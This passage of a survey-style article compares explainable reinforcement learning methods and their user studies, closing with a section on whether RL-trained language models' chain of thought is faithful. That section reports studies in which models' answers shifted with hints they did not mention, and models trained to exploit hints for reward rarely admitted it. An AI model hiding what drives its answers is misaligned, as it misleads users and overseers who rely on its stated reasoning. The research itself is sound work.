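| Model transforms | The learning algorithm | Only by retraining | Shown | Shown | Open | Claimed | Symbolic model of the environment, the user's expectation |
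| Reward decomposition | Control of the Q-network | No | Shown | Workaround | Workaround | Open | Named reward sources |
| SAC-D | Control of the Q-networks | No | Not applicable | Claimed | Shown | Open | Named reward sources |
| Influence predictors | Every step of training | No | Claimed | Shown | Claimed | Claimed | Named reward sources, simulator or learned model |
| Belief maps | Q-values and every step of training | No | Shown | Open | No | Open | Small or binned state space |
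| Temporal reward decomposition | Control of the Q-network | Only by retraining | Shown | Open | Open | Open | Environment to train in |
| Embedded self-predictions | Control of the Q-network | No | Shown | Open | Open | Open | Features chosen by people |
| Concept bottlenecks | Control of the policy network | No | Open | Shown | Open | Open | Concept labels |

Outside assistants have been demonstrated on more kinds of agent than built-in explanations have, but most claims that a method works with "any" agent rest on tests with one or two algorithms. Each approach has been demonstrated once on continuous control, and neither has been demonstrated on model-based agents. What a method takes from the agent is a better predictor of which algorithms it works with than whether it is an outside assistant or built in.

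### Agents without a Q-value for each action

PPO and A2C agents have no Q-value for each action, but VIPER uses Q-values to weight states and HIGHLIGHTS uses them to rank clips.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaces the missing Q(*s*, *a*) with the logarithm of the action's probability. The idea comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In the simplest case, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(*s*, *a*), so the logarithm of the probability equals the Q-value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. This amount cancels out when VIPER subtracts the worst action's value from the best action's value.

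The substitute is less reliable if the agent learned with little or no entropy bonus. With Q-values of 6.56 and 6.39, a maximum-entropy robot would go down 54% of the time, and the difference between the log probabilities would be the correct 0.17. An ordinary PPO robot might go down 99% of the time, a difference of 4.6. If it also walks past the stairwell 99% of the time, the difference there is 4.6 too, although the gap in Q-values is 17.1, so VIPER would treat the two states as equally important. The PPO agent that Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained in Crafter had no entropy bonus, so its probabilities would reflect how settled a choice was but not how much reward depended on it.

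DAgger avoids the problem because it uses only the teacher's chosen action, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes. However, its trees are harder to read than VIPER's, which Bastani and colleagues report are an order of magnitude smaller. A developer who wants a readable agent but doesn't need to explain an existing one can also train a tree directly, as *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does with trees of at most 16 leaves.

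VIPER extracts a tree from a trained expert. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the methods that work only with discrete actions, so *MAVIPER* (2022) is too broad in saying that the expert can be trained with any single-agent algorithm. Even with a suitable algorithm, the extracted tree performs poorly when trees are a bad approximation of the expert, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns.

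DQN agents cause the opposite problem for REACT, which scores an episode partly by the average probability of the agent's actions. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so every probability would be 1 and this part of the score would be the same for every episode. An assistant could convert the Q-values into probabilities with SARFA's formula, but the probabilities would depend on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward would make the agent look more certain without changing its actions.

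### Actions without a list of alternatives

A SAC agent chooses a quantity, such as a force of 2.31 newtons, instead of picking an action from a list. VIPER therefore cannot look up the worst action, and ProtoX cannot add up the evidence for each action. STACHE would find a "different" action after almost any change to the state, because the force would differ in some decimal place.

One workaround is to divide each quantity in the action into bins. The robot arm in Altmann and colleagues' tests is moved by a force with three components, so ten bins per component would give 1,000 actions. Seven separately controlled joints would give 10 million. Another workaround is to let the user propose one alternative, as TalkToAgent does when it simulates more cautious pump settings. SAC's Q-network can score both the chosen action and the proposed one. HIGHLIGHTS could similarly score a random sample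 of actions, although the lowest score might belong to an action the agent rarely tried.

REACT needs no alternative action. Altmann and colleagues applied it to SAC agents trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps to move the arm's gripper to a target. Returns from the usual starting position improved slightly with training, from about −1.8 to −1.6, but the median return from the positions REACT selected fell. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the longer-trained agents had overfitted to the usual starting position.

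SAC-D can explain which rewards matter to a continuous action. MacGlashan and colleagues change an actor-critic algorithm in three steps. They give the Q-network one output for each source of reward and train each output with its own reward. They then add the outputs together, with a weight for each source, before the algorithm improves its policy:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ *w*_c Q_c(*s*, *a*)

SAC also pays the agent a bonus for varied actions, which becomes one more source.

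Applied directly, these steps performed significantly worse than SAC. One reason is that SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Suppose one network estimates 7 for the goal and −2 for falls, a total of 5, while the other estimates 6 and −0.5, a total of 5.5. Taking the lower estimate for each part gives 6 − 2 = 4, which is below both totals. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore take all the parts from the network with the lower total.

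They also found that training for one source could interfere with training for another. They addressed this with CAGrad, which adjusts each update to favour the source that is improving least. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC on average across eight continuous tasks, although its scores varied more. In Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the version without CAGrad did worse than all the others.

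MacGlashan and colleagues measure a source's influence on an action by how far the best action moves when they leave that source out of the sum. Suppose a robot chooses its speed *a*, and the goal contributes −(*a* − 2)², the risk of a fall contributes −3*a*², and a charging bonus contributes 50 at any speed. The best speed is 0.5. Without the risk of a fall it would be 2, so the risk has an influence of 1.5. Without the goal it would be 0, so the goal has an influence of 0.5. The charging bonus has the largest value but no influence. Finding the best continuous action takes a lot of computing, so in practice the researchers compare the small adjustments that training would make to the policy with and without each source.

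MacGlashan and colleagues say their approach suits a broad class of actor-critic algorithms. It suits PPO and A2C less well, because they usually learn the value of a state but not of each action. The designer can still split the state value by source, but at the junction this would give 6.56 for the goal and 0 for the stairs, because the robot goes down. To get the values for going up, the assistant would have to simulate that step and read the split value of the next state, which the agent may have visited too rarely to value correctly.

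### States, memory and learned models

Belief maps need an entry for every state, which is impossible if a state consists of continuous quantities. Yau and colleagues therefore divided the four quantities in the cart-pole task into 3, 3, 6 and 3 bins, which makes 162 states. Their DQN agent received the four exact quantities, but the network that produced its belief map received only the bin, so the map is coarser than the information the agent acts on. They also suggest methods that estimate a continuous distribution of future states, but their tests used bins.

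Dividing continuous values into bins would also let STACHE search continuous states, but it would miss any change of action between two grid points. With 100 values for each of four quantities, the grid would have 100 million states. Elashkin and Grumberg also assume a deterministic policy. If a PPO agent chooses at random between two likely actions, STACHE has to explain a version of the agent that always takes the likelier one.

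An agent with a recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it can act differently on two identical screens. Suppose the robot passed a sign reading "stairs ahead" and remembers it at the junction. A tree or STACHE search that uses only the present view could not explain the robot's choice. Ragodos and colleagues treat the last few screens as one state, which works if the sign is still among them. In 2019, Koul and colleagues converted the memory of trained recurrent agents into a limited set of discrete states, which they could draw as a graph, but this requires access to the network. Clips and REACT episodes work unchanged because they show whole sequences, though the viewer still has to guess what the agent remembered.

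Model-based agents should be easier to explain, because their learned model can replace an outside simulator. The model could also show what the agent expects, including where it is wrong. For example, a model learned by the blackjack agent would include its overestimate of the risk of going bust. Alabdulkarim and colleagues mention that a learned model could replace their simulator, but they did not use a model-based agent because they wanted to keep their experiment minimal. Finkelstein and colleagues say their approach supports model-based algorithms, but the learning algorithms they list for their tests are all model-free.

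### Influence predictors as a middle ground

Influence predictors are a built-in method, but they can use a different learning algorithm from the agent's. In MiniGrid, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent with PPO but used two DQNs as its predictors. This works because DQN can learn from steps chosen by another policy. The predictors need the state, action, reward and next state, but not Q-values from the agent, which has none.

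In Crafter, the agent and its fifteen predictors all used PPO. PPO normally learns from its own recent actions, but these predictors had to learn from the agent's. They had access to the agent's latest batch of experience, including its action probabilities. Each predictor kept its own copy of the batch and calculated its own value estimates.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that any core reinforcement learning algorithm can train the predictors. Their experiments support this for two algorithms, but the agent was an actor-critic trained with PPO both times. The predictors could plausibly work alongside a DQN or SAC agent, but this is untested. DQN predictors would also have trouble with continuous actions, because their update takes the maximum over all next actions, which can't be listed when actions are continuous.

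The method does not depend on the learning algorithm, but it does depend on access to training. Alabdulkarim and colleagues need only to observe the agent's steps as it learns, which an owner cannot arrange after training has finished. DQN predictors could probably learn later from a complete log of the training. New recordings of the finished robot would not be enough, because it never goes near the stairs. An owner could force it up the upper corridor in a simulator, but the predictors would then learn about the simulator instead of the robot's experience.

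### What the additions cost

The next table gives estimates of what some of these methods add to an agent. The network sizes for belief maps are calculated from the layers that Yau and colleagues list. The estimate for SAC-D assumes ten outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units in LunarLander.

| Method and task | Extra networks | Extra size or memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors, MiniGrid | 2 | Two buffers of up to 50,000 steps | Alongside 1.2 million agent steps |
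| Influence predictors, Crafter | 15 | Fifteen copies of each batch | Alongside 9.0 million agent steps |
| Belief map, cart-pole | 1 | 4.0 million parameters, beside 68,000 for the agent | Alongside the agent |
| Belief map, taxi | 1 | 3.9 million parameters, beside 1.0 million for the agent | Alongside the agent |
| SAC-D, LunarLander | 0 | About 3% more parameters in each Q-network | Replaces normal training |
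| Model transforms | 0 | None that the agent keeps | 600,000 to 1 million episodes per agent |

SAC-D adds so little because its outputs share the rest of the network. It still needs extra computation, since CAGrad calculates a separate adjustment for each source. The fifteen Crafter predictors share nothing except the agent's experience. Judging by their settings, each is about as large as the agent's network, so learning would take roughly sixteen times the computation of training the agent alone. The game has to run only once, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained everything on a single graphics processor.

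Memory use is easier to reduce. A buffer of 50,000 greyscale screens of 84 × 84 pixels takes about 350 megabytes, so fifteen DQN predictors with separate buffers would need more than 5 gigabytes. But those buffers would hold the same screens and actions and differ only in the rewards, so one shared buffer with fifteen rewards per step would take little more space than a single predictor's buffer.

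Adding any of these methods to a finished agent usually means repeating its training. Temporal reward decomposition reduces the retraining needed by starting from the old agent, but it still took 5 million steps per game.

Some outside methods need even more computation. With ten possible changes to the environment, there are 175 ways to combine up to three of them, and Finkelstein and colleagues' basic search may have to retrain the agent for each one. They reduced the work by starting from an agent that had already learned and testing changes in groups. In one environment, this cut the time to less than a seventh. The faster search was less thorough, but in every environment the retrained agent did what the user expected in at least 84% of the relevant states. STACHE, by contrast, needs at most 500 queries to explain a decision in the taxi task, because the task has only 500 states.

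### Three worked choices

Suppose a city inspector can send situations to a company's delivery robot and see which action it would take, but has no Q-values, simulator or training record. If the situations consist of named factors, STACHE is a good choice for explaining a single disputed decision. Four factors with ten values each give 10,000 states, so querying all of them at one per second would take less than three hours. For an overview, the inspector could query many realistic situations and fit a decision tree to the answers. DAgger would improve the tree, but it needs a simulator in which the tree can act. If the inputs are images, ProtoX could learn from recorded choices instead. If the robot has a memory, the inspector must submit whole sequences of situations. None of these methods would reveal the robot's penalty for a fall.

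A hospital that inherits a PPO-trained robot and its simulator, but no training record, can do more. It could use REACT to look for starting positions from which the robot fails. In one of Altmann and colleagues' grids, a PPO agent reached its goal with a return of 36 from the usual start, but its return was below −50 from some others. To explain the choice at the junction, the hospital could force the robot to go up, then let it follow its policy and count the falls.

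Estimating the two Q-values this way takes many trips, because each upward trip is worth either 8.10 or −9 and the average of a few is unreliable. Bringing the standard error down to half the 0.17 difference between the two routes would take about 3,600 trips. The falls can also be used to train a separate predictor, like Ruggeri and colleagues', that estimates the probability of a fall at each step. None of this would reveal mistaken expectations that the robot formed in training.

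Before training a robot, a developer should list the sources of reward, because reward decomposition, SAC-D and influence predictors all need them. Reward decomposition is a low-overhead choice for a DQN agent, as is SAC-D for an agent that controls forces. For a PPO agent, influence predictors have the best evidence. The developer should also save every training step, so that someone can later count how often the robot fell. A log as long as the Crafter run takes less than half a gigabyte if each step is stored as twelve numbers, but over 60 gigabytes if it is stored as an 84 × 84 screen. With reward decomposition or SAC-D, training an ordinary agent as well is worthwhile, to check that the additional outputs haven't made the robot worse. Influence predictors don't need this check because they don't affect the robot's choices.

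## Do the explanations help people understand the agent?

An explanation can suit the learning algorithm, require little computation and match the agent closely, yet still not help its user understand the agent. Researchers can find out whether explanations help only by testing them on people, and few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

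Some researchers who do run such studies ask participants to predict the agent's next action. Others ask them to identify its goal, choose the better of two agents, find a fault or act with the agent's help. These tasks need different knowledge. For example, someone could predict the robot's next turn without knowing about the stairs.

### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill or ghost it ate. The third earned half a point for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly.

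The researchers recruited 100 people online and asked them to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. The explanations were a clip of a similar past situation, a chart and text showing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps (temporal reward decomposition), a sentence describing the next action, and a SARFA saliency map. In the table, "confident answers" are those participants marked as confident or very confident.

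| Explanation | Camp | Correct answers | Participants with at least 3 of 4 correct | Confident answers that were correct | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | Outside | 53.0% | 44 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over time | Built-in | 34.9% | 9 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | Outside | 28.7% | 8 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | Outside | 22.5% | 5 | 24% | 3.23 |

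A person who guessed would be right 25% of the time, and about 5 in 100 guessers would get at least three answers right. Only the clips led to clearly better results than guessing for all four goals. They worked best for the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts (69.3% correct) and worst for the agent that ate dots (40.5%), which participants often mistook for the hunter. The two look alike because the hunter also passes over dots on its way to a pill.

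The predicted rewards mainly helped participants identify one of the four goals. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, but were right only about 30% of the time for the other three. Only the dying agent had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign alone. To tell the others apart, they had to connect the size and frequency of the rewards with each goal. For example, a steady half point per step would indicate the agent whose goal was to survive.

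With the description of the next action, participants identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. That figure overstates how well they recognized it, because they chose "survive" more often than any other answer, whichever agent they were judging. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged 23%.

The saliency maps misled people in a consistent way. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the network relies on different parts of the screen for a given goal than viewers expect, so viewers infer the wrong purpose from the highlighted areas. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers misread saliency maps in much the same way in their own papers.

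The experiment has several limits. It used one game and one learning algorithm, and four questions per explanation are too few to measure one person's understanding well. Some participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the researchers did not check whether people kept paying attention. The agents also sometimes acted against their own goals. Towers and his co-authors had developed the two most successful methods themselves.

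The clips also had an advantage that may have little to do with explanation. They show many steps of behaviour, and viewers can infer an agent's goal when they see it run straight into ghosts. The experiment did not include an ordinary recording of what the agent did next, so it is unclear whether retrieving similar situations helps more than watching the agent for longer.

### Predicting the next action

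Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their influence predictors with 81 people in four groups of about 20. In the MiniGrid world, the agent had to go up or down past coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. Participants predicted the direction and then saw the right answer. Three of the groups also saw an explanation.

The program selected which shapes were dangerous only after the participant's first prediction, and always made that prediction wrong, so everyone began with a mistake to correct. The same shapes stayed dangerous for the next two predictions, which measured how well participants had corrected their mistake.

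| Explanation | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from influence predictors | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the influence predictors and no explanation was statistically significant. The gap between 85.7% and 66.7% is a difference of four people (18 of 21 compared with 14 of 21). A study would need nearly 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

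The test also suited this kind of explanation. Participants typically read that the other route passed "dangerous blue obstacles", and anyone who remembered that blue was dangerous could answer the remaining questions. Those given Q-values saw only two numbers, such as 9.85 and 9.69, with no object named. The reasons participants wrote down fit this interpretation. In the influence-predictor group, 71% used the kinds of information in their explanation, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heatmaps. People in the other groups relied more on what they had already seen the agent do, which was often enough. With no explanation, 55% got both predictions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

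A sentence about blue obstacles is easy to remember because the world contains little else. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no participant results for Crafter, where explanations mention many more things.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, set a harder prediction task. In two-hour laboratory sessions, 124 people from a university, none of them computer science students, watched an agent play a strategy game in which a tank repeatedly chooses what to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward decomposition as a bar chart, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing any explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later decisions.

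No group predicted best throughout, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. For three of the decisions, participants who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw neither made the best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both tried to combine several factors and chose the wrong target.

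The reward bars helped when the agent behaved strangely. It ignored enemy tanks, even one threatening a friendly city, unless a tank was the only enemy left. The two groups with reward bars made the best predictions in all three decisions that involved enemy tanks. These participants could see that destroying a fort was worth more to the agent than dealing with a tank. But only 19 of the 124 participants predicted the hardest of these decisions correctly.

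Other decisions hardly needed explaining. For four of the 14, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly. An average over all 14 would have hidden both the decisions where explanations helped and those where they made prediction harder.

### Describing a strategy and choosing the better agent

At the end of the session, the same participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues scored the answers mainly on four facts, including that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it prefers attacking enemies to attacking friends. On this task, the group with both explanations scored highest, and significantly higher than the group with neither. Seeing reward bars improved scores significantly (p = 0.012), while saliency maps had a weaker effect that was not significant (p = 0.086).

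The combination that led to the worst predictions for three decisions also led to the best descriptions. This may be because people can use anything they noticed in two hours in a description, but have to pick out the one relevant fact immediately to make a prediction.

Studies of HIGHLIGHTS mostly test whether people can choose the better agent. In two experiments with 88 participants in total, Amir and Amir asked people to compare Pac-Man agents of different quality. People who watched clips of important moments chose correctly more often than people who watched random clips. A variant of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips helped people further with the pair of agents that was hardest to tell apart.

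Huber and colleagues then tested whether saliency maps improve such clips. Their 133 participants watched three DQN agents with different rewards, named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and chose which agent they wanted to play for them. They received a small bonus for each right answer. The clips were selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, and shown with or without saliency maps.

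| Clips | Saliency maps | Chose the better agent | Score for naming important objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without maps did little better than a coin toss at choosing an agent. Without maps, better clips improved both scores significantly. Adding maps to the better clips changed almost nothing, and adding them to random clips lowered the score for naming objects. The maps may have improved written descriptions a little (p = 0.088), mostly because more people noticed that the agents paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. Most participants who saw maps did not mention them when justifying their answers.

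Among the nineteen participants who had studied AI or done research in it, those who saw maps chose the better agent more often than those who did not. Each group had only four or five such people, so the result is only a reason to run another study, but it would fit the view that experts and lay people need different explanations.

Towers and colleagues report that participants in two related experiments performed poorly but felt confident. In one, from 2023, Septon, Huber and colleagues combined clips with reward decomposition and asked people which of two agents, trained on different rewards, they thought was better. In the other, Huber, Demmler and colleagues asked people who had seen GANterfactual-RL's redrawn screens to name the two rewards that mattered most to an agent. People without the explanations might have done even worse, so the low scores don't rule out a benefit.

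### Finding a fault

Amitai and colleagues gave 13 graduate students an agent with a deliberate fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 directly above another car on the screen, and then started trying to hit other cars. Eight students could search for clips with ASQ-IT, and five watched 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected. After seeing two videos of the fault, the students suggested what might trigger it, then used their system to check. They received 3 points for the exact trigger and 1 point for a partly correct answer.

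The ASQ-IT group finished with an average of 1.88 points and the HIGHLIGHTS group with 1.40. Half of the ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. However, the HIGHLIGHTS users had made better guesses at the start, averaging 2.0 points compared with 1.0 for the ASQ-IT users. Four of the five had included the right trigger among their suggestions, but three of those four later replaced it with a more general answer. They couldn't ask for clips that would have shown which answer was right, and the clips selected for them often showed the moments before a crash but not the trigger.

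The sample is far too small to show that either system is better, and an ASQ-IT author conducted all the interviews. The way the two groups worked is more informative than their scores. An ASQ-IT user who suspected that lane 2 mattered could ask for clips of the agent in lane 2, and then for clips of it above a car in another lane. Six of the eight users revised their first idea, and four of those six improved their answers.

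Saliency maps may also be more useful for finding faults than for the tasks above. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added tell-tale pixels to a game screen and trained agents to depend on them. The maps helped people without AI training notice that these agents were looking at the wrong thing. This kind of fault is unusually easy to see on a map because the agent responds to pixels that should not matter.

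Anderson and colleagues' agent had an unplanned fault. Because it was trained with SARSA, it predicted large penalties for hitting its own side, as if it still made random exploratory moves. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. The fault would have been hard to find from behaviour alone, because the agent almost always chose sensible targets. This is the best evidence from a user study that built-in explanations can reveal something that watching the agent does not, but it also shows that most people will miss it.

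### Taking advice and working together

In everyday use, people may care less about describing an agent than about making good decisions with its help. *ADESSE*, by Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, explains the advice of a system that predicts where passengers will want a taxi and recommends the driver's next move. It shows a coloured map of demand and supply, arrows for the recommended move from every square, and a short list of the factors behind a prediction. In a game, people who saw these explanations earned more, decided faster and were more satisfied than people who saw explanations from LIME, which can consist of five separate saliency maps for a single move.

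Higher earnings do not necessarily mean that people understood the adviser better, because a map of where passengers are likely to be would help even a driver who ignored the advice. Schleibaum and colleagues had also expected LIME's maps to overwhelm people, so ADESSE did not have a strong competitor.

People who receive explanations during teamwork have to divide their attention between the explanations and the task. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 38 people to cook soup with an agent in Overcooked. The hierarchical agent had 12 named subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot. Some participants could read the agent's current subtask on the screen, others heard it spoken, and the rest received no explanation.

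People without explanations scored 125 points on average and people with explanations scored 114, but the difference was not significant. Participants who heard the explanations improved fastest, by 11.2 points per session, followed by those who read them (8.0) and those who had none (5.4). This difference was not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that their study was too small to reliably detect effects of this size, which would take about 60 people per group. They had between 10 and 14.

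The participants were also mostly experienced gamers, who may quickly work out what a partner is doing by watching. They would learn little from a message like "I want to put the onion in the pot", especially if the agent is already carrying an onion. Several people who were shown the messages did not notice them until later sessions.

### What the rankings say about the two camps

None of these experiments isolates the effect of using an outside assistant rather than a built-in explanation, because the explanations also differ in content, wording and medium. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, people identified the agent's goal best with an outside assistant, second best with a built-in explanation and worst with two other outside assistants. The top two explanations both show what may happen after the next action, while the bottom two concern only that action. For identifying a goal, how far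 ahead an explanation extends therefore seems to matter more than whether it is built in.

The built-in explanation did best in the grid-world experiment, but it was compared only with two other displays of the agent's values. Participants did not see clips or a readable surrogate, the alternatives that someone outside the company would be most likely to have. Reward bars helped people describe the tank's strategy more than saliency maps did, but saliency maps are one of the weaker outside methods. They added little or nothing in most of these studies, whereas clips, another outside method, worked well for identifying goals and choosing agents.

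A fairer comparison would give two groups the same agent, task and form of explanation. For the robot at the junction, one group could read a sentence from influence predictors, such as "The upper route passes the stairs." The other could read a sentence from a policy graph, such as "The robot fell on one in ten upward trips." If both groups predicted the robot's behavior equally well, the case for built-in explanations would have to rest on their faithfulness or on the hidden faults they reveal.

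The choice of task affects how well such a comparison would detect false explanations. Participants who wrongly learned from an explanation that blue obstacles were dangerous would make wrong predictions in the next episode, but they might give the explanation the highest rating if they were only asked to rate it.

### Confidence, satisfaction and trust

Many studies ask people how well they understood the agent, which is much easier than testing them, but the answers can be misleading. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants were confident or very confident in 54% of their 1,600 answers, and 62% of these confident answers were wrong. Their ratings of how easy the explanations were to use and how well they understood them did not match their accuracy either. The description of the next action was rated almost the same for understanding as the clips (3.50 and 3.56), although participants using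 it did hardly better than guessing. The predicted rewards ranked second for accuracy but last in every rating.

People's confidence predicted their accuracy better with some explanations than with others. With clips, accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, excluding five answers marked very unconfident. With descriptions of the next action, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time, less often than guesses would be. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and Towers and colleagues' participants may have thought they understood the agent because they understood the sentence.

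The grid-world participants judged the usefulness of their explanations more accurately. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that 89% of those who found the explanations useful made both predictions correctly. Participants saw the right answer after every prediction, which gave them some evidence of whether an explanation had helped. They also rated the influence predictors above the heatmap for completeness, satisfaction and understandability, and above the Q-values for understandability.

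Influence predictors received the highest average rating for every quality except trust. Higher trust is not always better, since an operator should distrust a bad agent. Huber and colleagues therefore measured trust by having people choose an agent to play for them. In the cooking study, people who heard the agent's intentions tended to trust it less, although the difference was not significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages exposed when the agent announced one subtask and then switched to another. If so, the lower trust was partly justified.

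Losing confidence can also be a good result. Six of the eight students who used ASQ-IT changed their confidence in a way that matched what they had found. Four of these six became less sure because their theory had failed or they realised they had not found the exact trigger. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users also became less confident, but because they could not find clips to test their ideas.

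### Workload

Reward bars gave participants a better understanding of the agent than saliency maps alone, but participants who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand. Anderson and colleagues measured this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure.

People who saw both explanations felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the bars and the maps would predict. They could look at up to four rows of saliency maps, while the group with maps alone had one. One person who saw both explanations complained that finding the main reason for a move was "confusing all around".

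Designers can reduce the workload by explaining less often. Fernandes and Sardinha found in pilot tests that continuously displaying the agent's subtasks overwhelmed people, so they showed messages only when they mattered for coordination, such as when the person was blocking the agent's way, and at least six seconds apart. With these limits, participants who received explanations did not report a significantly higher workload than those who received none.

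Anderson and colleagues recommend letting users ask for explanations, because a decision that puzzles one person may be obvious to another. ASQ-IT does this, but users first have to learn how to ask. Amitai and colleagues tested its menus separately by giving 40 lay people about ten minutes of training and then asking them to match queries with clips and descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking what had to stay the same during the clip. Participants found the system effective but rated its efficiency as neutral. Several wanted fewer menu options. The missing features participants mentioned most often were controls for the agent's speed and its distance from other cars.

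## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents in these user studies could not produce language, so researchers had to supply the explanations. Many of the most capable agents of 2026 are language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning, and these agents write out their reasoning before they act. Anyone with access to this text, called the chain of thought, can read it without a special tool. It resembles a built-in explanation, but nobody designed it as one, and experiments show that it often omits factors that changed the agent's answer.

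### What the training rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the network gives each possible token. If the agent uses tools, the text also includes its commands and their results. The network first learns to predict ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then trains it on tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, with a reward when a program or another model judges the result to be right.

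Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this stage, works without a critic. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward replaces V(*s*). Suppose one of four attempts gives the right answer and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25, before GRPO adjusts for the spread of the rewards. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely, including those in its reasoning, even if the reasoning is false or incomplete, because the reward depends only on the answer.

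The model writes its answer after the reasoning and can use what it has written, much as an agent with a concept bottleneck uses its concepts. But the probability of an attempt is

P(reasoning, answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

and the last factor still contains the question. The network can work out an answer directly from the question and write reasoning that played little part in it. The tag-playing robots with a residual channel had a similar way around their concepts, as did the Causal Self-Talk agent when its memory was intact.

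### Do models mention what changed their answer?

Researchers cannot easily read a model's actual reasoning from its network, so they test whether its written reasoning is faithful by looking for contradictions, or by introducing an influence and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions they asked models. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask again, adding a hint that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

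Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers cannot treat length as a sign that an explanation is complete. When models had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint.

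| Study | Model or type of hint | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 models | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 models | 89.9% |
| Young | All models, hints that appeal to consistency | 35.5% |
| Young | All models, hints about what the user believes | 53.9% |

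The training method and model family predicted these rates better than the number of parameters did. Models were least open about the influence of consistency and the user's opinion, whereas Young had expected them to be least open about hints hidden in metadata or the grading code. Everyday users are much more likely to supply the first two influences, by referring to an earlier answer or stating a view.

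Small differences between models in how often they acknowledge hints mean little, because the measured rate depends on the method used to classify acknowledgements. Three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and for hints about the user's opinion, some classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hints when they answer. Part of the gap may exist simply because answers are shorter than reasoning and omit most of it. The keyword search also seems to overcount acknowledgements, because its average for all 12 models is nearly as high as the best model's score in the main test.

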